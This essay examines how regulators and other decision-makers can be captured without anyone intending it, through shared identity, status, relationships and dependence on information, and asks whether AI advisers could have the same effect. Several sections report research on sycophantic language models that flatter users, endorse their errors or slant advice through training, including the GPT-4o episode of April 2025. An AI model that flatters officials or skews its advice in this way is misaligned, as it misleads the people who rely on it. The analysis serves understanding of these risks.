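# Capture of decision-makers without a captor's intent: shared worldview, status, reliance and AI advice

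## What capture means, and where intent enters the definition

In the study of government, capture is a lasting shift in a decision-maker's choices away from the interest they are there to serve and toward another. The decision-maker can be anyone with authority over other people's interests, such as a minister, regulator, judge or chief executive. The captor is the party whose interest or outlook the decision-maker comes to serve. In most accounts the captor wants this to happen, as when a railroad courts the commission that sets its rates. Some scholars hold that officials can shift in the same way without such effort, by absorbing the outlook of people they admire and depend on. The same could happen to officials who take advice from an AI system. Whether a decision-maker can be captured when nobody is trying to capture them depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "capture" means,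 which scholars disagree about.

### Regulation as a purchase

Material capture works through money, jobs, votes or threats. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic statement of the idea, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation and that the state then runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. Only the state can lawfully coerce, and an industry can use that power mainly to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, curb substitute products and fix prices. Political parties need votes and resources, which the industry supplies through campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses little and has little reason to study the question. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost consumers $5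 billion a year but was worth no more to refiners than $2.5 billion in cash. Refiners still had good reason to choose the quota, because a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners to share it.

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, and he made little effort to prove intent. He treated regulation as something an industry buys, which implies intent, and he thought a policy's real purpose could be inferred from its effects. In his study of truck weights, he found that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where the average railroad haul was longer. He read this as a sign of railroad influence, since trucks threatened the railroads mostly on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese relay a rival explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. States with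 long hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. The same figures would then fit a legislature that was protecting the public.

### A definition with intent in it

Carpenter and the historian David Moss wrote their definition to counter this habit of inferring purposes from results. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they call regulation captured when it consistently or repeatedly serves the regulated industry at the public's expense, and when this happens "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They use "industry" as shorthand and allow that the captor could be a labor union or an activist group.

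Carpenter and Moss derive three tests from the definition, and a claim of capture must pass all three. First, the claimant must set out a model of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning that others can argue with it and show it to be mistaken. They do not say which model to use. Some people would use the repeated choices of democratic majorities, and others a calculation from welfare economics. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket using statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. Second, the claimant must show that policy shifted away from the public interest, so defined, and toward the industry. Third, the claimant must show action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Showing only that the industry had a motive or that some firms gained is not enough.

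In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach calls their definition exceptionally demanding, chiefly because the public interest is so hard to determine. Carpenter and Moss name only one American case that seems to come close to meeting it, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938. Even in that case, they think the industry's role remains hard to prove.

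They also grade capture by the damage it does. Capture is weak when special interests have lowered the value of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it. It is strong when the public would do better with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Suppose that a safety rule would be worth 100 to the public if nobody had interfered. Industry pressure that cuts its value to 60 is weak capture, and pressure that takes it to minus 10 is strong capture. The scale measures harm to the public and takes no account of the regulator's loyalties, so a regulator who thinks only of the industry may still produce a weakly captured rule, provided that the rule does more good than harm. (In the ProMarket piece Carpenter draws the line differently: capture is strong when the industry in effect writes and carries out the policy.)

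Carpenter and Moss include intent in the definition because an industry can benefit from regulation for reasons that have nothing to do with capture. The agency may have drifted or made a mistake. The interests of the industry and the public may happen to coincide, or the industry's gain may be a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, criticizes several generations of research for seldom ruling out such explanations when agency decisions matched an industry's wishes.

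One of the book's case studies, which Wallach summarizes, shows how the mistake happens. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers took this as a textbook case of capture, since existing stations stood to gain from a shortage of channels. Moss and co-author Jonathan Decker examined the record and found that radio engineers were worried about interference, manufacturers were worried that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies. The broadcasters were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

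Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may lead them to under-diagnose capture, because intent is hard to document. They judge that over-diagnosis is currently much more common.

Capture requires intent only from the captor, and the captured official may not know it has happened. Carpenter and Moss say that officials may not be fully aware of how far others have shaped their behavior in cultural capture, James Kwak's term for capture through group identity, status and social relationships. They still hold cultural capture to the same standard as every other kind, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit. Carpenter's wording for ProMarket is looser because it omits the clause on intent, though he still separates industry pressure from other causes that he considers unrelated to capture.

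### Four situations

"Intent" covers several states of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a criminal law template that many American states have adapted, distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Criminal law uses these grades to measure blame, but here they help distinguish four ways in which a decision-maker's choices might come to serve someone else. The relationship between a bank and its supervisor can illustrate them.

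In the first situation, a party aims to capture. The bank offers well-paid jobs to departing supervisors so that those who remain will go easy on it. Under the Code, a person acts purposely when it is their "conscious object" to cause the result, which need not be their final goal. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. By that reasoning, a bank that cares only about profit still intends capture if it seeks lenient supervision as a means to profit. A party can also intend a result that is unlikely, as an assassin does when he shoots at a target at extreme range and hits it.

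In the second situation, the party aims at something else but foresees the effect. The bank lends its analysts to a short-staffed agency to speed up the approval of a new product, knowing that the agency's staff will come to measure risk as the bank does. The Code calls this acting "knowingly", which means being aware that the result is practically certain, and English lawyers call it oblique intent. Ashton uses an example from the Law Commission for England and Wales, in which a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off.

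The third situation is carelessness. The bank's lawyers may have warned that lending analysts could skew the agency's judgment, and the bank lent them anyway. That resembles recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Or nobody at the bank may have considered the risk when they should have, which is closer to negligence. In both cases the Code requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have acted, so ordinary oversight is not enough.

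In the fourth situation, nobody is trying to influence supervision. Supervisors and bankers went to the same universities, read the same newspapers and have dinner with one another. The supervisors come to see the world as the bankers do, and the bank benefits.

From here on, "intent" means only the first situation, acting in order to bring about the result. Carpenter and Moss are less consistent. In one passage they require that an industry "actively and knowingly" push regulation off course, which might include the second situation. When they discuss cultural capture, they ask whether firms set out in advance to achieve the outcome, which seems to exclude it. The third and fourth situations don't count as intent on either reading.

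### How training can slant a language model

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a program into its assistant, ChatGPT. Developers start with a base model, already trained on text, and tune it on examples of good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals may cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

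Human approval has long been one of the main signals used to train language models. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and developers train a second model to predict those choices and score new answers. But people sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or supply arguments for what they already think. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. The results for these old models are less durable than the paper's evidence about the cause. In 15,000 human comparisons of answers, matching the user's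 views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though they also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

How does a mild preference among raters become a marked habit in a model? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out mathematically (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In an idealized version of the training, the chance of an answer y afterwards is proportional to

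(chance of y before training) × e^(β × reward of y),

where β stands for how hard the training pushes toward reward. Any trait that goes along with a high reward therefore becomes more common. Say that a base model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and that endorsing scores one point higher than correcting. With β = 1 the share rises to about 40%, and with β = 2 to about 65%. If endorsing scores one point lower, the share falls to about 8% at β = 1. So the training magnifies whatever tilt the reward already has, in either direction, and it has little to work on where the base model almost never endorses the mistake in the first place.

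Shapira and colleagues then measured the tilt in publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a user's error, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the top-scoring answer from larger batches, sycophancy became more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others, as the theory predicts.

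Newer evidence points to a more limited role for human raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest when the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was plus 23.4 points in one collection and minus 2.3 in another. The results evidently depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they have been told to judge.

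Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the same researchers at Meta, tested a second route. Developers increasingly let one model grade another against written criteria, which may name values such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. Those who include these values are not asking for flattery. But a small model trained under criteria that stressed such values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained under criteria that played them down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they were likely to cause it; values drawn at random moved the model in both directions.

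A commercial release in April 2025 followed a similar pattern. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model with several changes, including a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's written guidelines told the model not to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". This was plainly not the first situation on the scale above. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because test results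 and user reactions were good. The episode therefore falls somewhere around the third situation for flattery, and in the fourth for any public officials among the users.

The same process can also produce trained framing, a steady slant in what a model mentions, omits, recommends or treats as normal, left by its training and serving no goal of the model. Sycophancy, by contrast, depends on the user. Shapira and colleagues note that it can favor opposite answers to the same question, depending on which side the user is on. A sycophantic model would tell two ministers who disagree about a tax that each has a point, while a model with trained framing would give both the same slant. If the people or programs that score answers tend to like proposals for gradual reform, perhaps because these sound balanced, a model may come to recommend gradual reform to both ministers and leave out bolder options.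 The central theorem applies to any measurable trait of an answer, not only agreement, and shows that such a slant can arise without anyone choosing it. The theorem does not show how large the slants in current models are.

### An AI with no goal of its own

Both tendencies raise the question of whether the model itself could intend anything. Ashton holds that an agent can intend only results it foresees, and observes that some learning algorithms, including some that play games better than any human, never explicitly predict what their actions will lead to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention for AI agents and is stricter in one respect. It requires the agent to want the result, so foreseen side effects do not count as intended.

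Here, "an AI with no goal of its own" means only that the model does not choose its answers to influence the decision-maker's choices. Any influence its answers do have is a side effect of training, and the model would have given the same answers if they had influenced nobody. The phrase does not imply that AI systems in general lack goals. It also excludes a model that follows a hidden instruction to promote a company's products, because the company has that aim and uses the model as a tool.

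The intent of the people around the model is a separate question. A developer who trains a model on user approval may know that it will agree with officials too much, may have ignored warnings about this, or may never have considered officials at all. Ashton describes a related difficulty in criminal law, where a program that learns harmful behavior without instruction can leave a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no one is criminally responsible. A ministry that relies on the developer's model could receive exactly the same advice in all three cases, so it could not tell from the advice alone which case applied.

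## How regulators can be captured without being paid

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, who lived in California, sued Citibank over late fees on her two credit cards. One card charged $15 for each month her minimum payment was more than 25 days late. She argued that California law forbade such fees. South Dakota, where the Citibank company that issued her cards was located, allowed them. The National Bank Act of 1864 lets a national bank charge customers in any state the rate of interest that its home state permits, so the courts had to decide whether a late fee counts as "interest".

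The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule in March 1995 that counted credit card late fees as interest. The Comptroller made the rule final in February 1996, after California's courts had sided with Citibank, and joined the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Comptroller of the Currency*, which supported the bank. That June, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously deferred to the new rule in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.* (1996), even though lawsuits, including Smiley's own, had prompted it.

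*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), by the law professor James Kwak, begins with this case. Twenty-five states and several consumer organizations had supported Smiley, while fifteen states and the American Bankers Association had supported the other side. The Comptroller's office went on to override more state law. It proposed two further rules in 2003 and received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the great majority opposed the plan. The office made some changes but kept the core of the plan.

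This looks like an industry buying regulation, as Stigler described, and material motives may have played a part. Officials often moved on to jobs in finance, and another banking agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, seems to have courted fee-paying banks by promising lax rules. But there was also a respectable public case for the Comptroller's rule. A bank that can charge late fees need not raise interest rates for everyone, and a bank that can ignore fifty sets of state fee rules may be able to lend more cheaply. The high courts of California and Colorado had read the statute the same way, and Kwak allows that the Comptroller could have reached his view just by interpreting the law. An official who believed these arguments could have supported the rule without being bribed. Kwak thinks it plausible that many officials did believe them, and asks why people at several agencies found contested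 arguments so convincing when the arguments suited banks.

He argues that officials' beliefs depend partly on who puts an argument to them and on how they get along with that person. He singles out identity, status and relationships. Suppose an agency employee meets a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. The employee may see her as one of his own kind because they went to the same law school, look up to her because she earns several times his salary, or want to stay on good terms because their children are at school together. Any of these can influence him without the other two.

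### Identity, status and relationships

People favor members of their own group even when the group was formed at random or by some trivial trait. Experimenters show this by sorting strangers into such groups and letting them divide money. In a study by Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li that Kwak cites, participants gave more to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier found a similar effect among officer trainees in the Swiss army, who were more trusting and more trustworthy toward members of their own platoon than toward other trainees. Trainees were assigned to platoons at random, so this trust cannot have come from choosing like-minded company.

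Identity also shapes how people see their own job. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton propose that people get satisfaction from identifying with a group, and that how much they get depends on the group's social standing, how closely they resemble its ideal member, and how well their conduct matches what they expect of the group. A regulator who thinks of herself as a steward of efficient markets will therefore be more open to treating late fees as interest than one who thinks of herself as a defender of ordinary customers, even if both want the public to be better off.

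Kwak argues that both effects favored the banks. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. With so many people moving between the regulators and the industry, the two sides were in effect the same people at different points in their careers. Before Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators for that purpose. When the new bureau's start-up team visited a large financial institution that year, a company executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. The person, who worked for the institution's regular regulator, told him, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose recruits tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment.

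Status can affect how people are treated even when it is arbitrary. Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", in effect at random, though the participants thought the stars had earned the title. Everyone then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers offered the stars more. They may have thought that people who did well on the quiz deserved more or would reject a low offer, but even then, as Kwak points out, status in one field was affecting treatment in another. In later experiments, high-status players did better in a market even when everyone could see that they had gained their status purely by chance.

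People also copy those they look up to. In an experiment on charitable giving by Cagri Kumru and Lise Vesterlund, low-status participants tended to imitate high-status participants who gave first, and the reverse was less common. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White cite a society that listens to its great turtle hunters on public affairs, although skill at hunting turtles is little evidence of political judgment. Kwak suggests that people copy those of higher status out of deference or because they hope to share in that prestige.

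Finance was prestigious before the crisis of 2007–2009. At one point banks and other financial firms were hiring 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. Financial economics had become a branch of applied mathematics, and several of its Nobel laureates advocated efficient markets and financial innovation. This prestige mattered when regulators considered letting statistical models set the capital that a bank must hold against losses. Officials who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between an untested method backed by famous economists and an old rule that everyone knew was wrong, which treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan. Trusting the economists wasn't foolish, since academic support can be a fair sign that a theory is right, but their prestige would have encouraged officials to trust them even if the theory had been wrong.

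Status did not always sway policymakers either. Raghuram Rajan's standing as one of the world's leading finance scholars got him a hearing at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference in 2005, where he said that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticized him strongly, and policy did not change.

Kwak's discussion of relationships begins with Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger who attended a meeting with Treasury officials in 2009. The Treasury paid no expenses and provided only cookies. Waldman left flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to the people he had met, and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". People want those they deal with regularly to think well of them, especially when those people can see what they do.

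In a trust game run by Steven Tadelis, one player could entrust money to another, who then decided whether to honor the trust or keep the gains. Players cooperated less when their partners could not observe their behavior. Partners changed at random and were often anonymous, so players had little to gain from a good reputation and probably just disliked looking bad. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but only if their shifts often overlapped.

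An official who saw consumer advocates every week would come to care about their opinion too, but in practice the banks were better able to keep coming back. Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that regulates derivatives, estimated in early 2011 that more than 90% of its 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with larger institutions or corporations. A coalition of hundreds of progressive groups had been active while Congress debated financial reform, but it could not match the industry's presence once the agencies began writing the detailed rules.

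The experiments show these tendencies in people who were dividing small sums or working at a checkout. No participant had to settle a technical question on the evidence, subject to review by colleagues and courts. The results make Kwak's account psychologically plausible, but they don't show how much a banker's prestige or time spent with bankers would change an actual rule.

### Osmosis and dependence on information

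Kwak's mechanisms describe how influence reaches an official, while the economist Willem Buiter was more concerned with what the official takes in. He used the term "cognitive regulatory capture" in 2008 to explain the Federal Reserve's response to the financial crisis. In the passage that Kwak quotes, officials absorb the aims, interests and perception of reality of those they regulate "as if by osmosis". Perception of reality is the important addition, and includes judgments about which losses endanger the whole economy and which remedies are normal. An official could absorb all of this without liking bankers or hoping to become one, and then misjudge the public interest while trying hard to serve it.

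Some officials adopt an industry's worldview because they have no other. Bagley points out in *Agency Hygiene* (2010) that an agency acting in good faith can still take part in capture if it depends on information from the firms it regulates and lacks the means to examine it skeptically. Kwak gives an example, though he does not classify it this way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let major investment banks calculate their net capital with their own internal models. In exchange, it gained new powers to oversee the banks, but it almost never used them. This is the human form of habitual reliance, which means using one source of advice so routinely that nobody checks it any more.

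Information can also overwhelm an agency that fully intends to check it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains how this happens when American agencies write rules. The law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives. Unlike an appeals court, which limits the length of briefs, the agency cannot limit the length or number of comments, and its staff must read them all. Court rulings encourage participants to put everything they might later need on the record. As the record grows longer and more technical, groups with little money cannot keep up and drop out, so the agency loses the people who would have challenged weak claims and pointed out what matters. It is left with a one-sided record and, usually, only one side likely to sue.

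Wagner calls the result "information capture" and says it can be "either the inadvertent or the strategic" product of excessive communication. It can happen even to officials who are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant firms are not trying to manipulate anyone. Those firms still benefit because they can afford to keep participating in the process.

Regulators can hear far more from business than from public interest groups. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) reports figures that Wagner and two co-authors compiled for 39 EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants. Business groups commented on all 39 rules and supplied 81% of the comments on an average rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Before publishing a proposal, the agency had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with business and 0.7 with public interest groups.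 Shapiro adds that this could affect a conscientious official because people judge how likely something is partly by the information most readily available to them (the availability heuristic). An official who hears every day about the burdens of regulation may come to overestimate them.

The evidence on outcomes is mixed. Wagner and her co-authors found that the EPA mostly changed its rules in the direction industry wanted, and that it weakened a rule in more places when industry had filed more comments. Other studies that Shapiro reviews could not confirm that industry gains from its dominance. Industry influence may not explain the link between comments and changes, since a badly drafted rule would attract more comments and also need more correction.

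Complexity makes all of these influences stronger. An official who cannot judge a proposal on its merits will rely more on other signs, such as the speaker's credentials or how far she trusts him, and may not notice that she is doing so. Henrich and Gil-White likewise hold that status matters most where people find it hard to learn for themselves. Technical detail also makes it harder to take part, which drives out the groups that might have offered a second opinion. In an interview with ProMarket, Kwak named technical difficulty as one of the main conditions for cultural capture, along with an industry that people see as good or as the future. He thought an organized opponent could offset both, as when telephone and cable companies fought technology firms over internet rules.

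### How much of this needs a strategy

Kwak's language often implies a captor. His chapter describes channels of influence that interest groups "can exploit", and he does not doubt that sophisticated groups pursue cultural capture wherever they can. He also says that cultural capture need not meet Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, mainly because the industry's position may be a reasonable view of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss separately require proof of intent. In the ProMarket interview, however, Kwak called cultural capture "an outcome more than a strategy", "not conspiratorial", and to some extent a natural side effect of how business is done. He added that a lobby group that read his chapter might try to exploit the effect more, and that firms may already be doing so.

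The psychological steps can happen without anyone planning them. The Swiss trainees gained their platoon-mates' extra trust just by being in the same platoon, and the quiz stars got better offers without campaigning for them. Much of what set off these steps in banking was not meant to influence regulators either. Bankers did not get rich in order to impress regulators, and people who moved between agencies and banks were mostly looking after their own careers.

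Firms act strategically mainly through contact and information. A firm may choose a lobbyist because she knows the official, fill his calendar with meetings, or submit more documents than its opponents can review. Even then, the firm may only want a favorable outcome on the current rule, and any lasting change in how the official sees the industry may be a side effect.

These mechanisms don't favor any particular interest unless someone uses them strategically. People side with their own group, whoever is in it, and care about the opinion of whoever keeps visiting. The banks gained because they already had the money, the graduates and the staying power. An account of capture without intent therefore has to explain why the influence favors one party, as well as how it works.

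### The objection that this is only persuasion

If an industry wins by changing officials' minds, it is hard to say what it has done wrong. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, argues that this kind of capture begins to look like the marketplace of ideas, where some ideas win and others lose. Almost any policy can pass as serving the public interest, so "capture" may come to mean little more than persuasion that the person using the word dislikes. Engstrom is also skeptical of material capture. He finds little solid evidence for it and notes that large, loosely organized interests often beat small, concentrated ones.

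In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post announcing his chapter, Kwak wrote that the hard part had been telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology". The chapter lists rival explanations for financial deregulation: academic finance seemed to justify free markets, think tanks and media outlets promoted them, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onward appointed officials who had favored deregulation long before they came to Washington. Kwak claims only that cultural capture probably contributed to deregulation too.

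Kwak also accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture was decisive. People always have several reasons for what they believe, and soft influences work best on beliefs that already have decent arguments behind them. An experiment could isolate the influence, but no agency will randomly assign its staff's social contacts. Kwak still argues that dropping the idea because it is hard to test would leave government with rules against bribery and similar practices but no defense against anything subtler. That is a good reason to take inexpensive precautions, such as having outsiders review an agency's analysis, but it is not evidence that cultural capture has happened anywhere.

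Kwak mentions one difference that researchers might observe. A regulator who sells decisions will switch sides for a better offer, and one convinced by evidence should change her mind when the evidence changes. A regulator who holds a view because of the people who share it may do neither, and Kwak calls such views "sticky". Researchers could in principle track which officials changed their views when the evidence changed. But committed ideologues are stubborn too, so this test would not distinguish cultural capture from ideology, the rival explanation that troubled Kwak most.

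By 2016 he had given up the point. "I completely concede the identification problem," Kwak wrote in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). He meant that several causes could each account for the same decision, and that the data to separate them, such as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children, hardly exist. (A joint initiative of the SSRC, the American Social Science Research Council, and the Tobin Project adds that culture is as hard to measure as capture.)

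In the same post, Kwak presented what he considered a smoking gun, an email from the head of the SEC team that had investigated complex mortgage securities, including a deal by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The email described people in the defendants' position as "good people who have done one bad thing". James Kidney, an SEC lawyer who wanted to pursue Goldman's senior executives, had warned colleagues against adopting Wall Street's way of thinking. Kwak read the email as sympathy for members of the same club. His theory needs this kind of evidence because the email records an official's attitude at the time, so the attitude doesn't have to be inferred from the result. But Kwak admitted that he could not judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case. If it would have lost, lawyers with no sympathy for Goldman might have made the same choice.

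### Could an AI adviser have these effects?

The experiments behind Kwak's theory had people on both sides, so they can't establish what happens when one side is a language model. They do indicate what an AI adviser would need in order to influence an official in the same ways.

An AI model seems able to influence officials through status. The quiz stars and the turtle hunters got favorable treatment outside the field in which they had apparently excelled. Similarly, an official who knows that a model can solve hard mathematical problems might give its advice on pension policy more weight than it deserves. The wish to share in someone's prestige probably matters less with a model than with bankers. Agreeing with bankers could make a regulator feel like part of a sophisticated club, but it is harder to see how agreeing with a model would do the same.

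An official's relationship with an AI adviser has some of the features that can lead to capture. She may consult it more often than she sees any lobbyist, and a sycophantic model could supply the kind of flattery that softened Waldman. But Tadelis's players and the cashiers responded to people who could see what they did, and the cashiers responded only to colleagues they would meet again. A model receives what the official types, but she won't meet it socially. She will feel pressure to keep its good opinion only if she cares what it thinks of her, or feels as though it has an opinion.

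It is an open question whether officials would trust a model as they trust colleagues. Among people, a trivial shared trait was enough for someone to count as "one of us", and a model that has picked up a ministry's vocabulary and agrees with its views would share more than that. Identity could also matter even if the official doesn't see the model as a colleague. She may see herself as both a steward of markets and a defender of customers. A model whose training led it to frame credit card fees as a question of market efficiency would appeal to the first identity, while one that started from households in debt would appeal to the second.

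Dependence on information carries over most directly to AI advice, because it requires no admiration, friendship or fellow feeling. An office without enough staff to check an industry's figures probably can't check a model's either. If it uses the model to summarize thousands of comments, it gains something like the filter that Wagner found missing, but the model's output then determines which arguments officials see. Human influence favored the banks because they were wealthy and persistent. If a model has no goal of its own, any consistent slant in its advice would have to come from its training, the material it summarizes, or the official's own opinions repeated back to her.

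## Formal models of how advice can mislead a careful listener

Economists and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models in which a listener weighs each piece of evidence correctly and is still misled. Unlike an official who gives in to flattery or prestige, this listener responds only to the evidence. The models also leave out friendship, admiration and fatigue, which makes it easier to see what an adviser has to do, and what the listener has to assume, for the listener to be misled. Here "model" means a mathematical model, and "chatbot" means an AI system that gives advice.

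### Trusting five reports

The careful listener in these models follows Bayes' rule, which sets how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a minister thinks it 60% likely, odds of 60 to 40 or 1.5, that a proposed bank rule would cut lending to small firms. An adviser passes her research reports one at a time. A report supports this claim with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, because some studies go wrong by chance. Each supporting report multiplies her odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. Five of them multiply her odds by about 69, to 104, which makes her 99% sure.

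Her arithmetic is right, but the ratio of 0.7 to 0.3 applies only if the adviser passes on reports regardless of what they conclude. Five reports from such an adviser would all support a false claim only about once in 400 times. But an adviser who passes on only supporting reports will deliver five of them whether the claim is true or false. The correct ratio is then 1, and the minister should have stayed at 60%.

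With these numbers, a trusting minister comes to believe the claim in the long run if more than half of the reports she sees support it. When the claim is false, only three reports in ten support it, so the adviser can mislead her permanently only by holding back more than four-sevenths of the contrary reports. If he holds back fewer, she still reaches the truth, but more slowly.

### Arguments too difficult to check

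Kwak suggested that regulators allowed banks to calculate their own capital needs partly because famous economists had endorsed the method. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, instead explain this decision with a model of a regulator who wants to choose correctly but is afraid of looking incompetent.

In their model, a bank is either good, with a 20% chance of distress, or bad, with an 80% chance. The bank knows which it is, but the regulator knows only that half of all banks are good. In their numerical example, tighter regulation causes society a loss of 4.4 units, and distress under loose regulation causes a loss of 10. Without more information, the regulator expects to lose 5 units under loose regulation (a 50% chance of losing 10), so he tightens it. If he were 60% sure the bank was good, the expected loss would fall to 4.4 and he would be willing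 to keep regulation loose.

The bank tries to get the regulator to 60% with an argument. Hakenes and Schnabel model arguments as balls in an urn, green for those against tighter regulation and red for those in favor. A good bank's urn is 80% green and a bad bank's is 20% green. The bank pays for each ball it draws, puts back the red ones and shows the regulator a green one. Each argument also has a complexity between 0 and 1, and the bank can use only arguments it understands, which in this example are those with a complexity of up to 0.7.

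The regulator knows that banks select what they show him, so he accepts only arguments above a minimum complexity. Complex arguments are no more reliable than simple ones in this model. The minimum just makes a usable argument harder to find, which puts off bad banks more because they have fewer green balls. If w is the width of the range he accepts, a share 1 − e^(−16w) of good banks will find an argument worth the search, and a share 1 − e^(−4w) of bad ones. (The 16 and the 4 are each bank's proportion of green balls times 20, the cost of regulation to the bank when an average draw costs 1.) His belief after hearing an acceptable argument is then

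chance that the bank is good = 0.5 × good share ÷ (0.5 × good share + 0.5 × bad share).

When he accepts arguments from 0.432 up to 0.7, about 99% of good banks and 66% of bad banks produce one, and he ends up exactly 60% sure that the bank is good, after allowing for having heard only one side.

Now suppose only half of regulators understand every argument, and the other half understand arguments up to 0.5. If the weaker regulators are willing to admit this, they ask for simpler arguments, accept an equally wide range lower on the scale, and decide exactly as well as the others.

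The harm comes when a regulator's future salary depends on how able he seems. An able regulator who hears a complex argument either accepts it or refutes it, so one who does neither reveals that he is less able. Less able regulators therefore accept arguments they cannot follow. Banks respond by risking complex arguments that, properly understood, count against them. With the example values, Hakenes and Schnabel's formulas imply that able regulators still let through about 66% of bad banks, while less able ones let through about 95%. Of the banks that a less able regulator lets through, about 51% are good, hardly more than if he let every bank through, and he does worse as banks become more sophisticated.

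In this model, limited understanding does harm only when someone has a reason to hide it, so Hakenes and Schnabel suggest protecting regulators from career pressure. They also suggest paying regulators enough to attract experts who can match the banks' experts, and adding rules simple enough to check, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets.

The bank's interest explains why it puts back the red balls and why it gambles on arguments that count against it. The regulator's fear of exposure does not depend on that interest, and he might equally approve complex advice from a source with nothing to gain. The effect on policy then depends on the source's errors. If a chatbot assesses 50 good banks and 50 bad ones and misjudges 10% of each, a regulator who follows it will mistakenly tighten the rules for five good banks and leave five bad ones alone. He makes ten mistakes, but 50 banks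 face tight rules, just as they would with perfect advice. If the chatbot instead misjudges ten bad banks and no good ones, he again makes ten mistakes, but only 40 banks face tight rules, so policy has shifted in the banks' favor even though the chatbot gained nothing by it.

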